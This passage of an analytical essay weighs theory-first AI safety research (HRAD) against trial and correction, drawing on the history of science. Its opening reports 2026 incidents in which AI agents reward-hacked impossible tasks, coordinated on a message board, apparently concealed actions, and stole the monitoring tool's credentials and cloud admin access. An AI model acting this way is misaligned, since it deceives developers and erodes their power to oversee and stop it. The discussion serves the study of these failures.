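None of this looks like a treacherous turn. The agents acted while people could still stop them, and they left plenty of evidence. If Fortune is right about the cover-up, they did conceal something, but concealment during a test is very different from years of patient good behaviour. In one of Anthropic's incidents, Mythos 5 correctly worked out that its planned action would be a real attack if its surroundings were real. It then persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation, so it expected no consequences and went ahead. The system Bostrom describes does expect consequences, which is why it behaves well.

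Still, the incidents cannot rule out a treacherous turn in a later system. A system that was waiting to turn would not cause incidents, so the 2026 record would look the same whether or not such a system existed. But the record does count against the idea that all serious failures would stay hidden until it was too late.

As for step 1, people could still intervene in every one of these cases, but sometimes only by hand and after the automatic protection had failed. After the attack on Hugging Face, agents also broke into OpenAI's own systems and read 956 stored secrets, including the credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alarm in June. They gained administrator access to part of the company's cloud infrastructure. They did not use this access to prevent OpenAI from stopping them, but a more capable system with the same access might have been able to. People's ability to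 intervene therefore depends on security measures that have already failed once.

### What the developers blamed

OpenAI's conclusions were mostly about training. Its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* lists among its lessons for alignment that reward hacking is common in training and evaluation, and that persistence is valuable in an agent but can amplify misalignment. According to Fortune, 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board were related to the hardest 22%, which fits the point about persistence. OpenAI found that it had inadvertently trained its models to cheat and to communicate with each other. It said it would expand its grading of how agents complete tasks, and reward them for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. Anthropic began repairing or removing the training environments that encouraged bad behaviour.

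The other causes were ordinary, such as a wrongly configured test, an alert that staff did not act on and a shut-off that did not work. A theory of ideal reasoning would have prevented none of these. The companies attributed the agents' behaviour to rewards for cheating and excessive persistence, not to a missing theory of reasoning. People had described reward hacking decades earlier, so it was hardly an unknown unknown, though its scale may have been.

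A supporter of HRAD can answer that the companies blamed training because training is what they know how to change. Two of the failures do relate to questions HRAD studies. An agent that cannot tell whether its surroundings are real has trouble locating itself in its model of the world, and one that never gives up on an impossible task has no good rule for deciding what is worth further effort. But the existing theory does not readily solve either problem.

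The developers do not claim to have solved the problem. Kai Chen, who runs OpenAI's alignment research team, said in *The Inside Story on Why OpenAI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* (2026) that it was "not something you can solve overnight", and Anthropic called the subject "unsettled science". Their remedies offer a fair test of Dewey's position. If better grading and repaired environments stop agents from cheating on impossible tasks, including tasks unlike those in training, trial and correction will have worked without a theory of reasoning. If the cheating keeps coming back in new forms, that will be the kind of early failure that Dewey thought could reveal a need for such a theory.

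## The comparison with basic science in physics and mathematics

After the incidents of 2026, the developers changed how they train and supervise their systems. HRAD researchers would rather start by explaining what good reasoning is. Dewey compared this with basic science, research that people begin because they lack an explanation for something, whether or not they have a use for it. He wrote that such research seems to have an outstanding record of uncovering important truths that would have been hard to predict, and cited the work of Michael Faraday, James Clerk Maxwell, Albert Einstein, John Nash and Alan Turing. He also wrote that basic science can provide a foundation for highly reliable engineering.

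Comparing this research to basic science in physics and mathematics implies that it finds important truths and makes engineering safer. AI safety needs research that does both, but some basic research in the history of technology has found important truths without making engineering safer.

Dewey's examples also vary in how closely they resemble HRAD. Faraday was an experimenter who knew little mathematics. In 1831, by winding coils and watching a needle, he discovered that a changing magnetic field produces a current. His work is a good example of basic science but a poor example of HRAD's method. Nash's subject, rational choice, is the closest to HRAD's. In 1950 he published a proof that every game with finitely many players and moves has an equilibrium, which is a set of strategies (possibly involving chance) where no player can gain by changing only their own strategy.

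That January, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation had two colleagues play a prisoner's dilemma 100 times. In equilibrium both players defect every time, but these two both cooperated in 60 of the rounds. Nash objected that the 100 rounds were one long game, not 100 separate tests. His theory was still very useful, for example to the economists who designed the US government's auctions of radio licences from 1994. People depart from the ideal it describes, and designers have had to run trials to find out how far they depart from it.

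### Which came first, the theory or the machine

| Technology | Main theory | First working version | Which led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio | Maxwell, 1865 | Marconi, 1895 | Theory, by 30 years |
| GPS, the satellite navigation system | Einstein, 1905 and 1915 | GPS test satellites, 1970s | Theory, by about 60 years |
| Programmable computers | Turing, 1936 | Konrad Zuse's Z3, 1941 | Theory, but Zuse did not know of it |
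| Codes close to the limit for a noisy line | Shannon, 1948 | Turbo codes, 1993 | Theory, by 45 years |
| Steam engines | Carnot, 1824; Clausius, 1850 | Newcomen, 1712 | Practice, by over a century |
| Ships | Navier and Stokes, 1822 to 1845 | Prehistory | Practice, by millennia |
| Aeroplanes | Theories of lift and drag, 1902 to 1918 | Wright brothers, 1903 | Practice, for the most part |

Radio is the strongest case for the claim that basic research finds important truths. Maxwell's equations implied that electric and magnetic disturbances travel through empty space as waves. In modern notation, their speed is

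v = 1 / √(ε₀μ₀)

The constants ε₀ and μ₀ describe the strength of electric and magnetic forces, and a physicist can measure them in a laboratory without reference to light. With ε₀ = 8.85 × 10⁻¹² and μ₀ = 1.26 × 10⁻⁶ in standard units, v is about 300,000 kilometres per second. The measurements available to Maxwell gave 310,740, and Hippolyte Fizeau had measured the speed of light as 314,858. Maxwell concluded that light is a wave of this kind. Heinrich Hertz produced much longer waves of the same kind in the late 1880s, and Guglielmo Marconi later used them to send messages. Someone trying to invent a wireless telegraph in 1865 would have had no reason to start with Maxwell's problem.

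Radio practice then got ahead of theory. Physicists expected radio waves to travel in straight lines and so not to follow the Earth's curve. But in December 1901 Marconi reported receiving a signal from across the Atlantic. The next year Arthur Kennelly and Oliver Heaviside each proposed that a layer high in the atmosphere sends the waves back down.

Turing's motives are disputed. *Agent foundations* (Altair, 2025), an essay by a researcher in the field, describes him as trying to understand computation so that people could build better computers. Two readers doubted this, and one of them, dsj, recalled from Andrew Hodges's biography that Turing wanted to solve a problem in pure mathematics, David Hilbert's question of whether a mechanical procedure could decide every mathematical statement. Altair replied that he was not very confident of his version. If the readers are right, Turing had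 no application in mind. He would then fit Dewey's description of basic science better, but he would be a weaker precedent for MIRI, which picks its problems because it wants to make AI safe.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who led AI research at Facebook at the time, gave counterexamples in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*. He argued that engineers have almost always built a technology before anyone had the theory behind it, citing the telescope, the steam engine, the aeroplane, radio and data communication (which preceded information theory), and the computer (which preceded computer science). He attributed this to theorists preferring simple phenomena and studying complicated ones only once they become important in practice.

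LeCun and Dewey can both cite communication and computing because they are dating different things. People sent telegrams for a century before Shannon, but nobody came close to the maximum rate of reliable communication over a noisy line until long after him. The steam engine also had some science behind it. Thomas Newcomen's engine worked because air pressure pushed a piston into a cylinder where steam had condensed, and natural philosophers had been studying air pressure since the 1640s, but he had no theory of heat. So whether theory or technology came first depends partly on which theory a historian counts as relevant, and neither list shows which usually comes first.

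Quanta Magazine's *The Uselessness of Useful Knowledge* (2021) accepts that knowledge can flow from theory to technology and back. In its examples, Einstein's principles led to satellite navigation, and steam engines led to the laws of thermodynamics. The title reverses that of Abraham Flexner's 1939 essay in praise of "useless" research.

### What the theories did for reliability

Shannon's theory of communication is the best precedent for what MIRI hopes to do. Suppose a noisy line flips each bit (a 0 or a 1) with probability 0.1. A sender can repeat every bit three times and let the receiver take the majority, which lowers the error rate to 2.8% but also cuts the speed to a third. Repeating five times gives 0.86% at a fifth of the speed. An engineer could reasonably conclude that near-perfect accuracy requires a speed near zero. Shannon proved in 1948 that it does not. A line that flips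 bits with probability p has a capacity of

C = 1 + p · log₂ p + (1 − p) · log₂(1 − p)

For p = 0.1 this is about 0.53, so at any speed below 53% of the line's full speed, some code makes errors as rare as the sender likes.

The proof shows that codes chosen at random do well on average, so it didn't give anyone a code that a machine could decode quickly. It took engineers 45 years to get near the limit, which Claude Berrou and colleagues did in 1993 with turbo codes. They developed these codes largely by experiment, and theorists then spent years working out why they did so well. But Shannon's formula gave engineers a target, even though no machine could reach it, and without the formula nobody could have known how close turbo codes came.

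Cryptography is a closer comparison for AI safety, because its designers have to defend against attacks they have not thought of. Windows on Theory's *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018) compares the subject before Shannon, and before Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman's work of 1976, to alchemy. Codebreakers kept breaking ciphers that had looked unbreakable. Shannon instead proved that one cipher, the one-time pad, is secure. The sender shifts each letter of the message by its own random number between 0 and 25 and never reuses the numbers. A three-letter message then has 26³ = 17,576 equally likely keys, and for every possible message exactly one of them produces the intercepted text. The text therefore reveals nothing except the message's length, however clever the attack.

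This is about the closest historical example of the protection against unknown unknowns in step 5 of Dewey's case. But the guarantee holds only when its conditions are met. In the 1940s the Soviet Union issued some pages of its pads twice, and American codebreakers eventually read all or part of about 3,000 messages. Engineers had also used machines of this type since about 1919, so the proof explained a method already in use.

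Relativity helped the engineers of GPS in a more ordinary way, by predicting an effect they had to allow for. A satellite's clock gains about 38 microseconds a day on clocks on the ground, because weaker gravity speeds it up by more than its motion slows it down. Light travels about 7 miles in that time, which is why Quanta Magazine says GPS would build up an error of 7 miles a day without Einstein's theory. According to the physicist Neil Ashby, some of those involved doubted the effect, so a satellite launched in 1977 carried a correction that controllers could switch on from the ground. They left it off for about twenty days and measured a gain of 442.5 parts in a trillion, compared with the 446.5 that the theory had predicted.

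Thermodynamics is the clearest case of a great truth that did little for safety. Sadi Carnot's work led to a limit on the share of heat that any engine can turn into work:

1 − T₂/T₁

T₁ is the temperature of the steam and T₂ that of the condenser, both measured from absolute zero. With steam at 150°C and a condenser at 40°C, the limit is 1 − 313/423, or 26%. A designer can learn from this how much coal an engine wastes, but not whether its boiler will burst. In April 1865, fifteen years after Rudolf Clausius stated the second law of thermodynamics, the boilers of the Mississippi steamboat *Sultana* exploded and more than 1,100 people died. The remedies for boiler explosions in the United States were inspection, insurance and, in 1915, an engineers' code that set rules for materials and workmanship and required boilers to be about five times as strong as their working pressure required. The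 fundamental theory did not answer the question on which lives depended, and a theory of ideal reasoning could have the same shortcoming. Designers might learn from it how well a system could reason, but little about how the one they have built will fail.

A good but incomplete theory can make a design more dangerous if engineers use it to justify removing a safety margin that protected against effects the theory leaves out. John Roebling designed the Brooklyn Bridge before anyone understood how wind makes a suspended deck oscillate, and he made its structure about six times as strong as he thought necessary. By the 1930s engineers had a better theory of how cables and deck share a steady load. Leon Moisseiff used it to justify a very slender deck for the Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State, with girders 8 feet deep instead of the 25-foot trusses in an earlier plan. The theory was correct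 for steady loads, but it did not cover the twisting that a steady wind can start and sustain. The bridge opened in July 1940, and a wind of about 40 miles an hour destroyed it that November.

### Expert systems, rockets and alchemists

Soares gave MIRI's version of the comparison in *MIRI's Approach*. He wrote that people are bad at predicting technology far ahead but reasonably good at laying theoretical foundations decades in advance, with enough effort. Besides Shannon's chess program, his examples were Turing and Alonzo Church's theory of computation and Andrey Kolmogorov's axioms for probability. He thought probability was a particularly good analogy because, for centuries, people who tried to make their ideas about uncertainty exact had reasoned themselves into paradoxes.

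The dates fit his argument poorly. Blaise Pascal and Pierre de Fermat worked out how to divide the stakes of an interrupted game in 1654, and Edmond Halley calculated fair prices for life annuities in 1693. Kolmogorov did not publish his axioms until 1933, so for more than two centuries people calculated odds, priced insurance and analysed astronomers' errors without satisfying foundations. They made mistakes, but they could usually correct them. Kolmogorov's work shows that a muddled subject can become clear, which is what MIRI hopes to achieve through "deconfusion", but it does not show that the clarity has to come before useful work.

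In the discussion below the post, Soares gave an example from AI. The expert systems of the 1970s used many improvised rules to draw conclusions from databases of facts. Judea Pearl and others then found a principled way to represent which uncertain facts depend on which, and this made a whole class of improvised methods obsolete. The systems' builders would therefore have been wrong to say that the world is too messy for anything better. Soares thought AI still lacked other tools of that importance.

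The commenter Soares was answering, jacob_cannell, replied that Pearl's methods had displaced expert systems in only a few fields, such as medical diagnosis. Improvised systems remained in use in robotics, speech recognition and computer vision until neural networks began to replace them. Soares also imagined asking a programmer from the future how an advanced AI builds its model of the world. He expected a clear explanation, but wondered whether jacob_cannell expected to hear that it was just a big neural net that somebody had trained for a long time. So far, the second answer is much closer to how developers work.

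The best-known version of the comparison is *The Rocket Alignment Problem*, a dialogue by MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, published by MIRI in 2018. It is set in a world with aircraft but no calculus or theory of gravity. Alfonso proposes to reach the Moon by pointing a craft at it and steering on the way. Beth, who works at an institute with the same initials as MIRI, answers that nobody yet knows how to aim a rocket at anything. Her colleagues are studying how an ideal cannon could fire a ball into orbit around a perfectly round, airless Earth. Alfonso objects that nobody is going to fire a spacecraft from a cannon.

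Beth agrees with him about cannons. Her point is that anyone who could plan a Moon landing would find the cannonball easy, so failing at it shows how much is missing. With Newton's physics the answer takes a few lines. In its first second the ball falls g/2, about 4.9 metres. Over a distance d, the surface of a round Earth of radius R drops away by about d²/2R. The ball stays at the same height if the two are equal:

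v²/2R = g/2, so v = √(gR)

With g = 9.8 metres per second squared and R = 6,370 kilometres, v is about 7.9 kilometres per second. Satellites in low orbit travel at about this speed, but no cannon of Newton's time came close to it. Beth also says that the mathematics is meant to raise the chance of success from roughly zero, which is the chance of reaching the Moon by pointing at it, rather than from 99% to 100%.

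The dialogue explains very well why researchers might study a problem that no real machine will face. "Tiling positions" in the story stands for tiling agents, and "logical undiscreteness" for logical uncertainty. But the dialogue is weak evidence that HRAD is on the right track. Readers side with Beth because they already know that calculus and gravity are the missing pieces. Nobody has that knowledge about AI, and a research institute in Beth's world could just as easily have spent its time on a mathematical theory of the celestial spirits that Alfonso mentions. Beth admits something like this when she says it is hard to know in advance which questions matter.

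The history of rocketry also partly supports Alfonso. NASA had Newton's theory and computers to apply it, yet its first six Ranger spacecraft failed between 1961 and early 1964, and one of them missed the Moon by about 37,000 kilometres. The seventh succeeded. Engineers needed both the theory and the failures, and they could tolerate the failures because a lost probe harmed nobody. MIRI argues that there might be no second attempt with an advanced AI system.

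Yudkowsky and Soares put the charge against AI developers more bluntly in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They titled the chapter on how the companies approach alignment "An Alchemy, Not a Science" (see the book's *Resources for Chapter 11*). According to Albergotti's summary in *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast* (2025), the complaint is that the companies are building software they do not understand.

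The comparison was already familiar in machine learning. In December 2017 Ali Rahimi and Ben Recht received a prize at NIPS, the field's main conference, and Rahimi used his speech to call machine learning alchemy. LeCun replied the next day that this was "insulting" and "wrong" (Synced, 2017). He also thought it was dangerous. By his account, researchers had neglected neural networks for more than ten years, even though they worked, because there was no guarantee that training would settle on a good answer. That neglect delayed progress on what became the field's most successful method, though someone who worries that AI is advancing too quickly might welcome the delay.

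Rahimi and Recht's goal differed from MIRI's. In *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017), they explained that by rigour they meant mainly better experiments, not more mathematical theory. They wanted researchers to run controlled experiments that explain why a method works, instead of the usual practice of trying things until a score went up. In *Response to Yann LeCun*, Rahimi added that "math for math's sake won't help" and asked for simple experiments and simple theorems.

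The history of alchemy suggests that a field can need careful measurement more than theory. Alchemists had plenty of theory. Many believed that all metals were mixtures of two principles, which they called sulphur and mercury, and that changing the proportions would produce gold. They made real discoveries, such as phosphorus in 1669, but chemistry advanced when people like Antoine Lavoisier weighed everything that went into and came out of a reaction. The Wright brothers did something similar in 1901. Their glider lifted far less than they had calculated from published figures, so they tested about 200 small wings in a home-made wind tunnel. They also worked out that a constant engineers had used since the eighteenth century was about 50% too high. They had no deep theory of flight, but they understood wings much better than their rivals did.

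One reply to LeCun, made by a critic named Gilbert in VentureBeat's *Even OpenAI's Ilya Sutskever calls deep learning alchemy*, is that earlier engineers, unlike AI developers, built on natural science whose basic mechanisms people already understood. Somebody designing a dam of any size, for example, knows what will hold it up. That is fair for modern dams, but not for Newcomen's engine or for most of the ships ever built. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, object that the book argues through parables and analogies where it should offer evidence. The alchemy comparison is open to the same objection. It fairly describes how little developers understand, but it is not by itself a reason to prefer HRAD to the careful experiments that Rahimi and Recht asked for.

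### Forgotten failures and a narrow choice of examples

A list of famous successes gives little evidence of how often research of this kind succeeds. An anonymous critic argued at length in reply to Altair that people hear about mathematics that unexpectedly became useful because the story is interesting, and don't hear about the rest. The critic, who seemed to have first-hand knowledge of academic mathematics, thought that the vast majority of pure mathematics will never have a practical use, however elegant it is.

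One forgotten failure is Lord Kelvin's 1867 theory that atoms are knotted rings in the ether, the fluid that physicists then believed filled all space. The theory was beautiful, since different knots would account for different elements and a knot in a perfect fluid could never come undone. Several able British physicists worked on it for about two decades, but it was wrong, and the ether does not exist. The mathematics of knots survived as a branch of pure mathematics, which biologists found useful a century later for describing tangled DNA.

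Another commenter, aysja, replied that most experiments also lead nowhere, so forgotten failures are not a reason to favour experiment over theory. Aysja added that a success rate does not measure how much the successes are worth. If theoretical programmes succeed 1% of the time and each success is worth 1,000 units, they yield 10 units on average, while programmes that succeed half the time, with each success worth 10 units, yield 5.

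This is a good reason for a society to pay for basic research, but it supports HRAD less strongly. A country that funds 1,000 programmes, each with a 1% chance of success, can expect about ten successes without needing to know beforehand which ones will succeed. MIRI's argument concerns a particular body of theory that has to be developed before a particular technology, and a success in another field, such as superconductors, would not make up for its failure. The general record of basic science can raise the estimated chance that HRAD will succeed, but only to the extent that HRAD resembles the programmes that succeeded.

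The critic also complained that the examples come almost entirely from physics and computation, where short mathematical laws happen to work very well. Computation might even be a lucky exception among the intuitive ideas people have tried to make exact. aysja's list does include one case from biology. In 1944, nine years before James Watson and Francis Crick described the structure of DNA, the physicist Erwin Schrödinger argued that hereditary material must be an "aperiodic crystal", a regular solid whose parts do not simply repeat.

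Medicine has harsher examples. In the 1980s doctors knew that heart-attack survivors with many irregular heartbeats were more likely to die suddenly, and they had drugs that suppressed the irregular beats. It seemed to follow that the drugs would prevent deaths, and many doctors prescribed them. A trial then compared two of these drugs with a placebo. In the full results, published in 1991, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of 743 on the placebo. Doctors learned that the treatment was killing people only because the trial was run. We can't settle from the history of other sciences whether theory will be as reliable for AI agents as it is for planets or as unreliable as it was for these patients, because that depends on the nature of intelligence.

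### The dispute over experiments

The theories on Dewey's list that describe nature all had to pass tests. Hertz checked Maxwell's, and observers of the 1919 eclipse checked Einstein's by measuring how far the Sun bends starlight. But Altair writes that he finds it hard even to think of how experiments would be relevant to his work on agents. He says that being asked what experiments he plans feels like being asked why he has not soldered up a prototype. He spends his time reading mathematics, thinking and trying to prove theorems.

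The powerful agents he wants to understand do not exist yet, and creating one to experiment on might be fatal. He does not think present AI models show the phenomenon in question. Chemists needed a great deal of data because everyday observation is consistent with countless theories of matter. With AI, he argues, people already know the underlying laws, such as the mathematics of computation and the learning algorithms, but do not understand what follows from them. He accepts that other kinds of safety research can benefit from experiments on existing models.

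The critic answered that researchers have two kinds of test subject, humans and current AI models, and can easily test the models repeatedly. A theory of agency that explains nothing about either may also explain nothing about the first very capable systems. One of the most important questions for researchers is how far real systems behave like agents at all, and they can't answer it by proving theorems. Without tests, a theorist can keep proving correct results about the wrong mathematical object and never discover the mistake.

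Altair then narrowed his claim, explaining that by "experiments" he had not meant all contact with reality. He constantly worries about whether his assumptions match the world, and he intends to apply a theory once he has one that makes strong claims. After more than three years he did not have one, and he would not be surprised if it took a few more. This is a reasonable position for a young theory, and Einstein's case gives it some support. General relativity passed its first test in 1915 without a new experiment, by explaining a drift in Mercury's orbit of 43 seconds of arc per century, known since 1859. The information was already there, as Altair says it is for agents. But the astronomers had an exact number that could have proved Einstein wrong, and Altair's essay does not identify anything comparable for agents.

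Nate Showell, another commenter, compared agent foundations to string theory, whose subject matter is also out of reach of experiment. Cole Wyeth, co-author of the work on putting AIXI inside its world, replied in the discussion of *Agent foundations* that the theory had already led him to expect language models to be fairly good at predicting sequences drawn from Solomonoff's universal distribution without special training, and they apparently were. He called the evidence very loose, but it does at least show that somebody can derive a test from this kind of theory and run it on an existing system.

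MIRI itself has not always avoided experiments. In *2018 update our new research directions*, Soares (2018) invited applications from people who wanted to see the old confusions "attacked with software and experimentation".

Altair also cites two sciences as precedents. He writes that cosmologists built a precise theory of the universe's origin without being able to intervene in anything. But cosmologists did make predictions. In 1948 Ralph Alpher and Robert Herman calculated that faint radiation at about 5 degrees above absolute zero should still fill the universe, and in 1965 Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson found it, at about 3 degrees.

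The other precedent is the nuclear physicists, who he says got their first reactions and detonations mostly right on the first try. Castle Bravo is one reason for the "mostly". The reactor is the more instructive case, because the physicists did not rely on theory alone. Before Enrico Fermi's group started the first reactor in Chicago in December 1942, they built 16 experimental piles of graphite and uranium that were too small to sustain a reaction. Let k be the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. If k is below 1, a source of neutrons placed in the pile produces a total of

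1 + k + k² + … = 1 / (1 − k)

times as many neutrons as it emits. That is 10 times for k = 0.9, 20 times for 0.95 and 100 times for 0.99. At k = 1 the reaction sustains itself. As the group added layers to the real pile, they measured the neutrons and plotted the inverse of this number, 1 − k, which falls steadily towards zero. They could therefore predict the layer at which the pile would start to run, and approach it slowly.

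This is the most attractive model for AI safety in the comparison. The physicists needed both theory to identify the one quantity that mattered, k, and harmless experiments to show how close it was to the dangerous value. They were also lucky that a small pile differs from a large one mainly in k. Nobody has found a similar quantity for AI agents, and extrapolating from weak systems would fail if a system behaved well only while it was weak. Looking for such a quantity would be a good use of theory, but it would require the experiments on weak systems that Altair leaves to others.

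### Studies of what basic research yields

Three large studies tried to use counts instead of anecdotes. In the 1960s the US Department of Defense ran Project Hindsight, which Chalmers Sherwin and Raymond Isenson described in *Science* in 1967. Teams of scientists and engineers traced 20 weapons systems back over roughly two decades to the pieces of research and development, called "events", that had made them possible. They identified 710 events. About 91% were technology and 9% science, and nearly all of the science had been done with a practical need in mind. Only 0.3% of the events, about two, came from research with no application in view.

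The National Science Foundation, which pays for much of America's basic research, sponsored a reply called TRACES. The IIT Research Institute published it in 1968. Its researchers went much further back in time to study the origins of five innovations: the contraceptive pill, the electron microscope, the video recorder, magnetic ferrites and a chemistry technique called matrix isolation. Of 341 key events, they attributed about 70% to research without a practical mission, 20% to research with one and 10% to development. The basic research peaked between 20 and 30 years before the innovation.

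Each study's findings suited its sponsor, but the time limit probably explains much of the difference between their results. Sherwin and Isenson themselves wrote that undirected science had been of immense value over fifty years or more, and that none of the scientific events they counted could have happened without the great theories of physics. Counting events also gives a minor improvement to a transistor the same weight as the discovery of a law of nature.

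Neither study can refute the objection about forgotten failures, because both started from successes and worked backwards. TRACES found about 240 pieces of basic research behind its five innovations. That is consistent with 24% of basic research contributing, if researchers had attempted 1,000 comparable pieces of work, or 0.24%, if they had attempted 100,000.

Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones avoided this problem in *The Dual Frontier* (2017) by starting from all the papers and patents they could find, 32 million research articles and 4.8 million US patents. They measured the shortest chain of citations linking papers to patents. A paper has distance 1 if a patent cites it directly, distance 2 if a patent cites another paper that cites it, and so on. Of the papers cited at least once, 80% were connected to a later patent, and 61% of patents were connected to an earlier paper. Most of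 those connected were two to four steps away. Mathematics was among the fields furthest from patents.

The 80% is impressive, but a paper could easily be connected to a patent through a chain of citations without having contributed anything to the invention. Suppose ten papers cite a given paper, ten others cite each of those ten, and the same happens once more. That makes 1,000 papers at the third step. If one paper in 100 appears in a patent, independently of the others, the chance that none of the 1,000 does is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. The study makes it hard to believe that basic research is isolated from invention, but it does not show how many inventions needed it.

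All three studies counted useful products, so they bear on whether basic research leads to things people can use. None of them measured whether products that rested on more theory failed less often or less badly, which is what the case for HRAD depends on. TRACES also suggests that basic research may take a long time to become useful. If the 20 to 30 years it found were typical, theory of the kind that MIRI proposed in 2014 would reach working systems between 2034 and 2044. That would be too late if very capable AI arrived sooner, unless researchers could shorten the delay.

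## Whether good reasoning has a compact theory

HRAD researchers hope that good reasoning has a short mathematical description, much as the physicists who built the first reactor could track the chain reaction with a single number, k. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, questioned that hope in September 2018 and called it "realism about rationality". According to *Something like realism about rationality*, a wiki page on the debate that followed, the participants could not agree on what the disagreement was about.

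### Momentum and fitness

Ngo compared two useful ideas from other sciences. One is momentum, which has an exact equation:

p = m · v

Here m is an object's mass and v its velocity. If a 2-kilogram trolley moving at 3 metres per second hits a 1-kilogram trolley at rest and sticks to it, the total momentum stays at 6 kilogram-metres per second, so the pair moves off at 2 metres per second, whatever the trolleys are made of.

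The other is evolutionary fitness, roughly the number of descendants an organism can expect to leave. Biologists need the idea, but they can't write a simple equation for a fox's fitness in terms of its basic traits. Thick fur, for example, can help or hurt a fox depending on the climate. Ngo thought an exact answer would basically require a description of the whole animal, its genes and its surroundings.

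Ngo defined realism about rationality as a mindset in which reasoning and intelligence are more like momentum than like fitness. People with this mindset find it natural to think that a simple and powerful framework describes intelligence, that there is one ideal decision theory, and that contradictory preferences are very bad even when they do no visible harm. Ngo did not count AIXI as such a framework, for the same reason that he wouldn't call physics a simple and powerful description of biology. One of his main reasons for doubting realism was that human and animal intelligence is messy, and so are neural networks, the closest copy of it so far.

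Vanessa Kosoy, who developed the infra-Bayesian approach, replied that biologists do study fitness mathematically. One of their standard equations is

p′ = p·w / (p·w + (1 − p)·v)

Here p is the share of a population that carries some gene variant, w is the carriers' average number of offspring, v is everyone else's average, and p′ is the carriers' share in the next generation. If 10% carry the variant and average 1.1 offspring while everyone else averages 1, the share rises to 10.9% after one generation and about 93% after fifty. The equation works equally well for foxes and bacteria, but it does not explain why the carriers have more offspring. Ngo answered Kosoy that mathematical models of evolution are true but "don't help you build better birds".

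Kosoy disagreed emphatically. She argued that someone who wanted to make a bird-like machine from scratch might well need a theory of machines that sustain and copy themselves. She also argued that engineers could not safely develop a car by trial and error alone, because it might explode too rarely for affordable tests to reveal the fault.

Kosoy mainly argued that a class can have a simple theory even when every member of it is complicated. No short equation gives the coastline of Africa, but a fairly simple theory of planets can explain which shapes of continent are possible. A human brain is like Africa, one arbitrary case full of evolutionary accidents. A theory of intelligence would cover all possible minds, and Kosoy considered it even more fundamental than physics, because people use reasoning to discover the laws of physics. Ngo replied that mathematics lets people analyse noughts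 and crosses but is still far more complicated than the game.

Kosoy's argument makes it plausible that some simple general theory exists. But such a theory won't supply the details needed for a particular problem, just as a theory of planets won't give a sailor a chart of the African coast. Kosoy expected the theory to help engineers roughly as complexity theory helps people who design algorithms, by helping them work out which guarantees they can hope for.

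Abram Demski, co-author of *Embedded Agency*, thought the research did not depend much on realism. He thought rationality was more like fitness than momentum, and somewhat agreed that there may be no such thing as perfect rationality. He compared MIRI to someone urging biologists to discover evolution because the similarities between animals need explaining, whether or not fitness has a formula. He described agent foundations as an attempt to take apart the ideal of perfect rationality that it inherited from Bayesian decision theory. He was pessimistic about a theory arriving in time, but worked on one because he was even more pessimistic about doing without it. People with more faith in other safety work therefore have less reason to follow him.

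Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, doubted that a theory of rationality would ever be precise enough for engineers to build much on it. By analogy, he thought people who want to know how antidepressants work should study what the drugs do to animals rather than the theory of evolutionary fitness, however fascinating that theory may be. He and Demski disagreed partly because they meant different things by denying realism about rationality. Shah took it to mean that a theory of rationality could be only about as exact as the political theory of liberalism, while Demski was thinking of a theory like population genetics, which is much more exact.

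Paul Christiano also expects the details of good reasoning to be messy. In his model of the mind, reflexes drive behaviour, and they produce and draw on conscious deliberation. If this model is right, a theory of ideal deliberation would leave out most of what makes a person competent.

By 2020 Ngo had narrowed his claim. He now stressed that some ideas make sense in comparisons but not when taken to an extreme. One animal can be fitter than another, but "perfect fitness" is meaningless, and he suspected the same of perfect rationality. He therefore thought researchers should start from how intelligence works in existing systems. Demski answered that logical induction already concerns reasoners with limited computing power, and defines good reasoning by how such reasoners improve.

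### Better algorithms can be more complicated

One commenter had agreed with Kosoy until Ngo's essay changed their mind. They gave the example of multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. The schoolbook method can be explained in a minute and takes n³ multiplications for two n-by-n matrices. For 2-by-2 matrices, that means 8 multiplications and 4 additions. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that takes 7 multiplications and 18 additions or subtractions. A computer can divide a large matrix into a 2-by-2 grid of blocks and use the same method again to multiply the blocks. For 1,024-by-1,024 matrices, this reduces the number of multiplications from 8¹⁰, about 1.07 billion, to 7¹⁰, about 282 million. The exponent of n falls from 3 to about 2.81.

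Later methods are far more elaborate. Strassen lowered the exponent to 2.48 with the laser method, and a year later Don Coppersmith and Shmuel Winograd published an algorithm that complemented it. Virtually every improvement since has combined the two, according to Quanta Magazine's *New Breakthrough Brings Matrix Multiplication Closer to Ideal* (2024). The exponent is now about 2.37, but the newest methods would save time only on grids too big for any real computer. The commenter concluded that "algorithms don't get simpler as they get better". If reasoning is similar, the best reasoners may be enormous collections of tricks.

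Kosoy saw two possibilities. The first is that there is a best exponent, with a method that people can understand. Quanta Magazine's *Matrix Multiplication Inches Closer to Mythic Goal* (2021) explains that many mathematicians hope for an exponent of two, though nobody knows whether they will reach it. The second is that the methods get longer without limit as the exponent falls. She expected a comprehensible proof in either case, so people would understand the problem even if they could not write down the best method. The commenter replied that machine learning can produce an algorithm that works well but is long and hard to prove anything about.

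Both of them can be right, because a task can have a short definition even if everything that performs it well is complicated. For example, the product of two matrices can be defined in one line. Similarly, a logical inductor is defined by the short rule that no trader may exploit the market, but that rule reveals little about the internal structure of an efficient one.

### Existence, discovery and resemblance

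The debate over realism conflates three claims: that a compact theory of good reasoning exists, that people can find it, and that capable systems will resemble what it describes. Ngo mostly disputed the first claim in his original essay. The worry about matrix multiplication is partly about the second, since a theory could exist but be too hard to find in time. Shah could accept the first two claims and still doubt that the theory would help.

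AIXI and logical induction are some evidence that parts of good reasoning have compact definitions. It is hard to test whether people can define the rest compactly until someone does. But researchers can already check whether trained models resemble ideal reasoners.

The usual reason to expect a resemblance is that incoherence leads to avoidable losses. Suppose an agent prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea, and will pay a penny for each swap it likes. Starting with tea, it pays for juice, then for coffee, then for tea again, and ends up where it started but three pennies poorer. Training that penalizes such losses should push a system towards consistent preferences. But the argument is weaker for a system that is never offered those swaps, or that refuses the third one.

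### Beliefs inside a transformer

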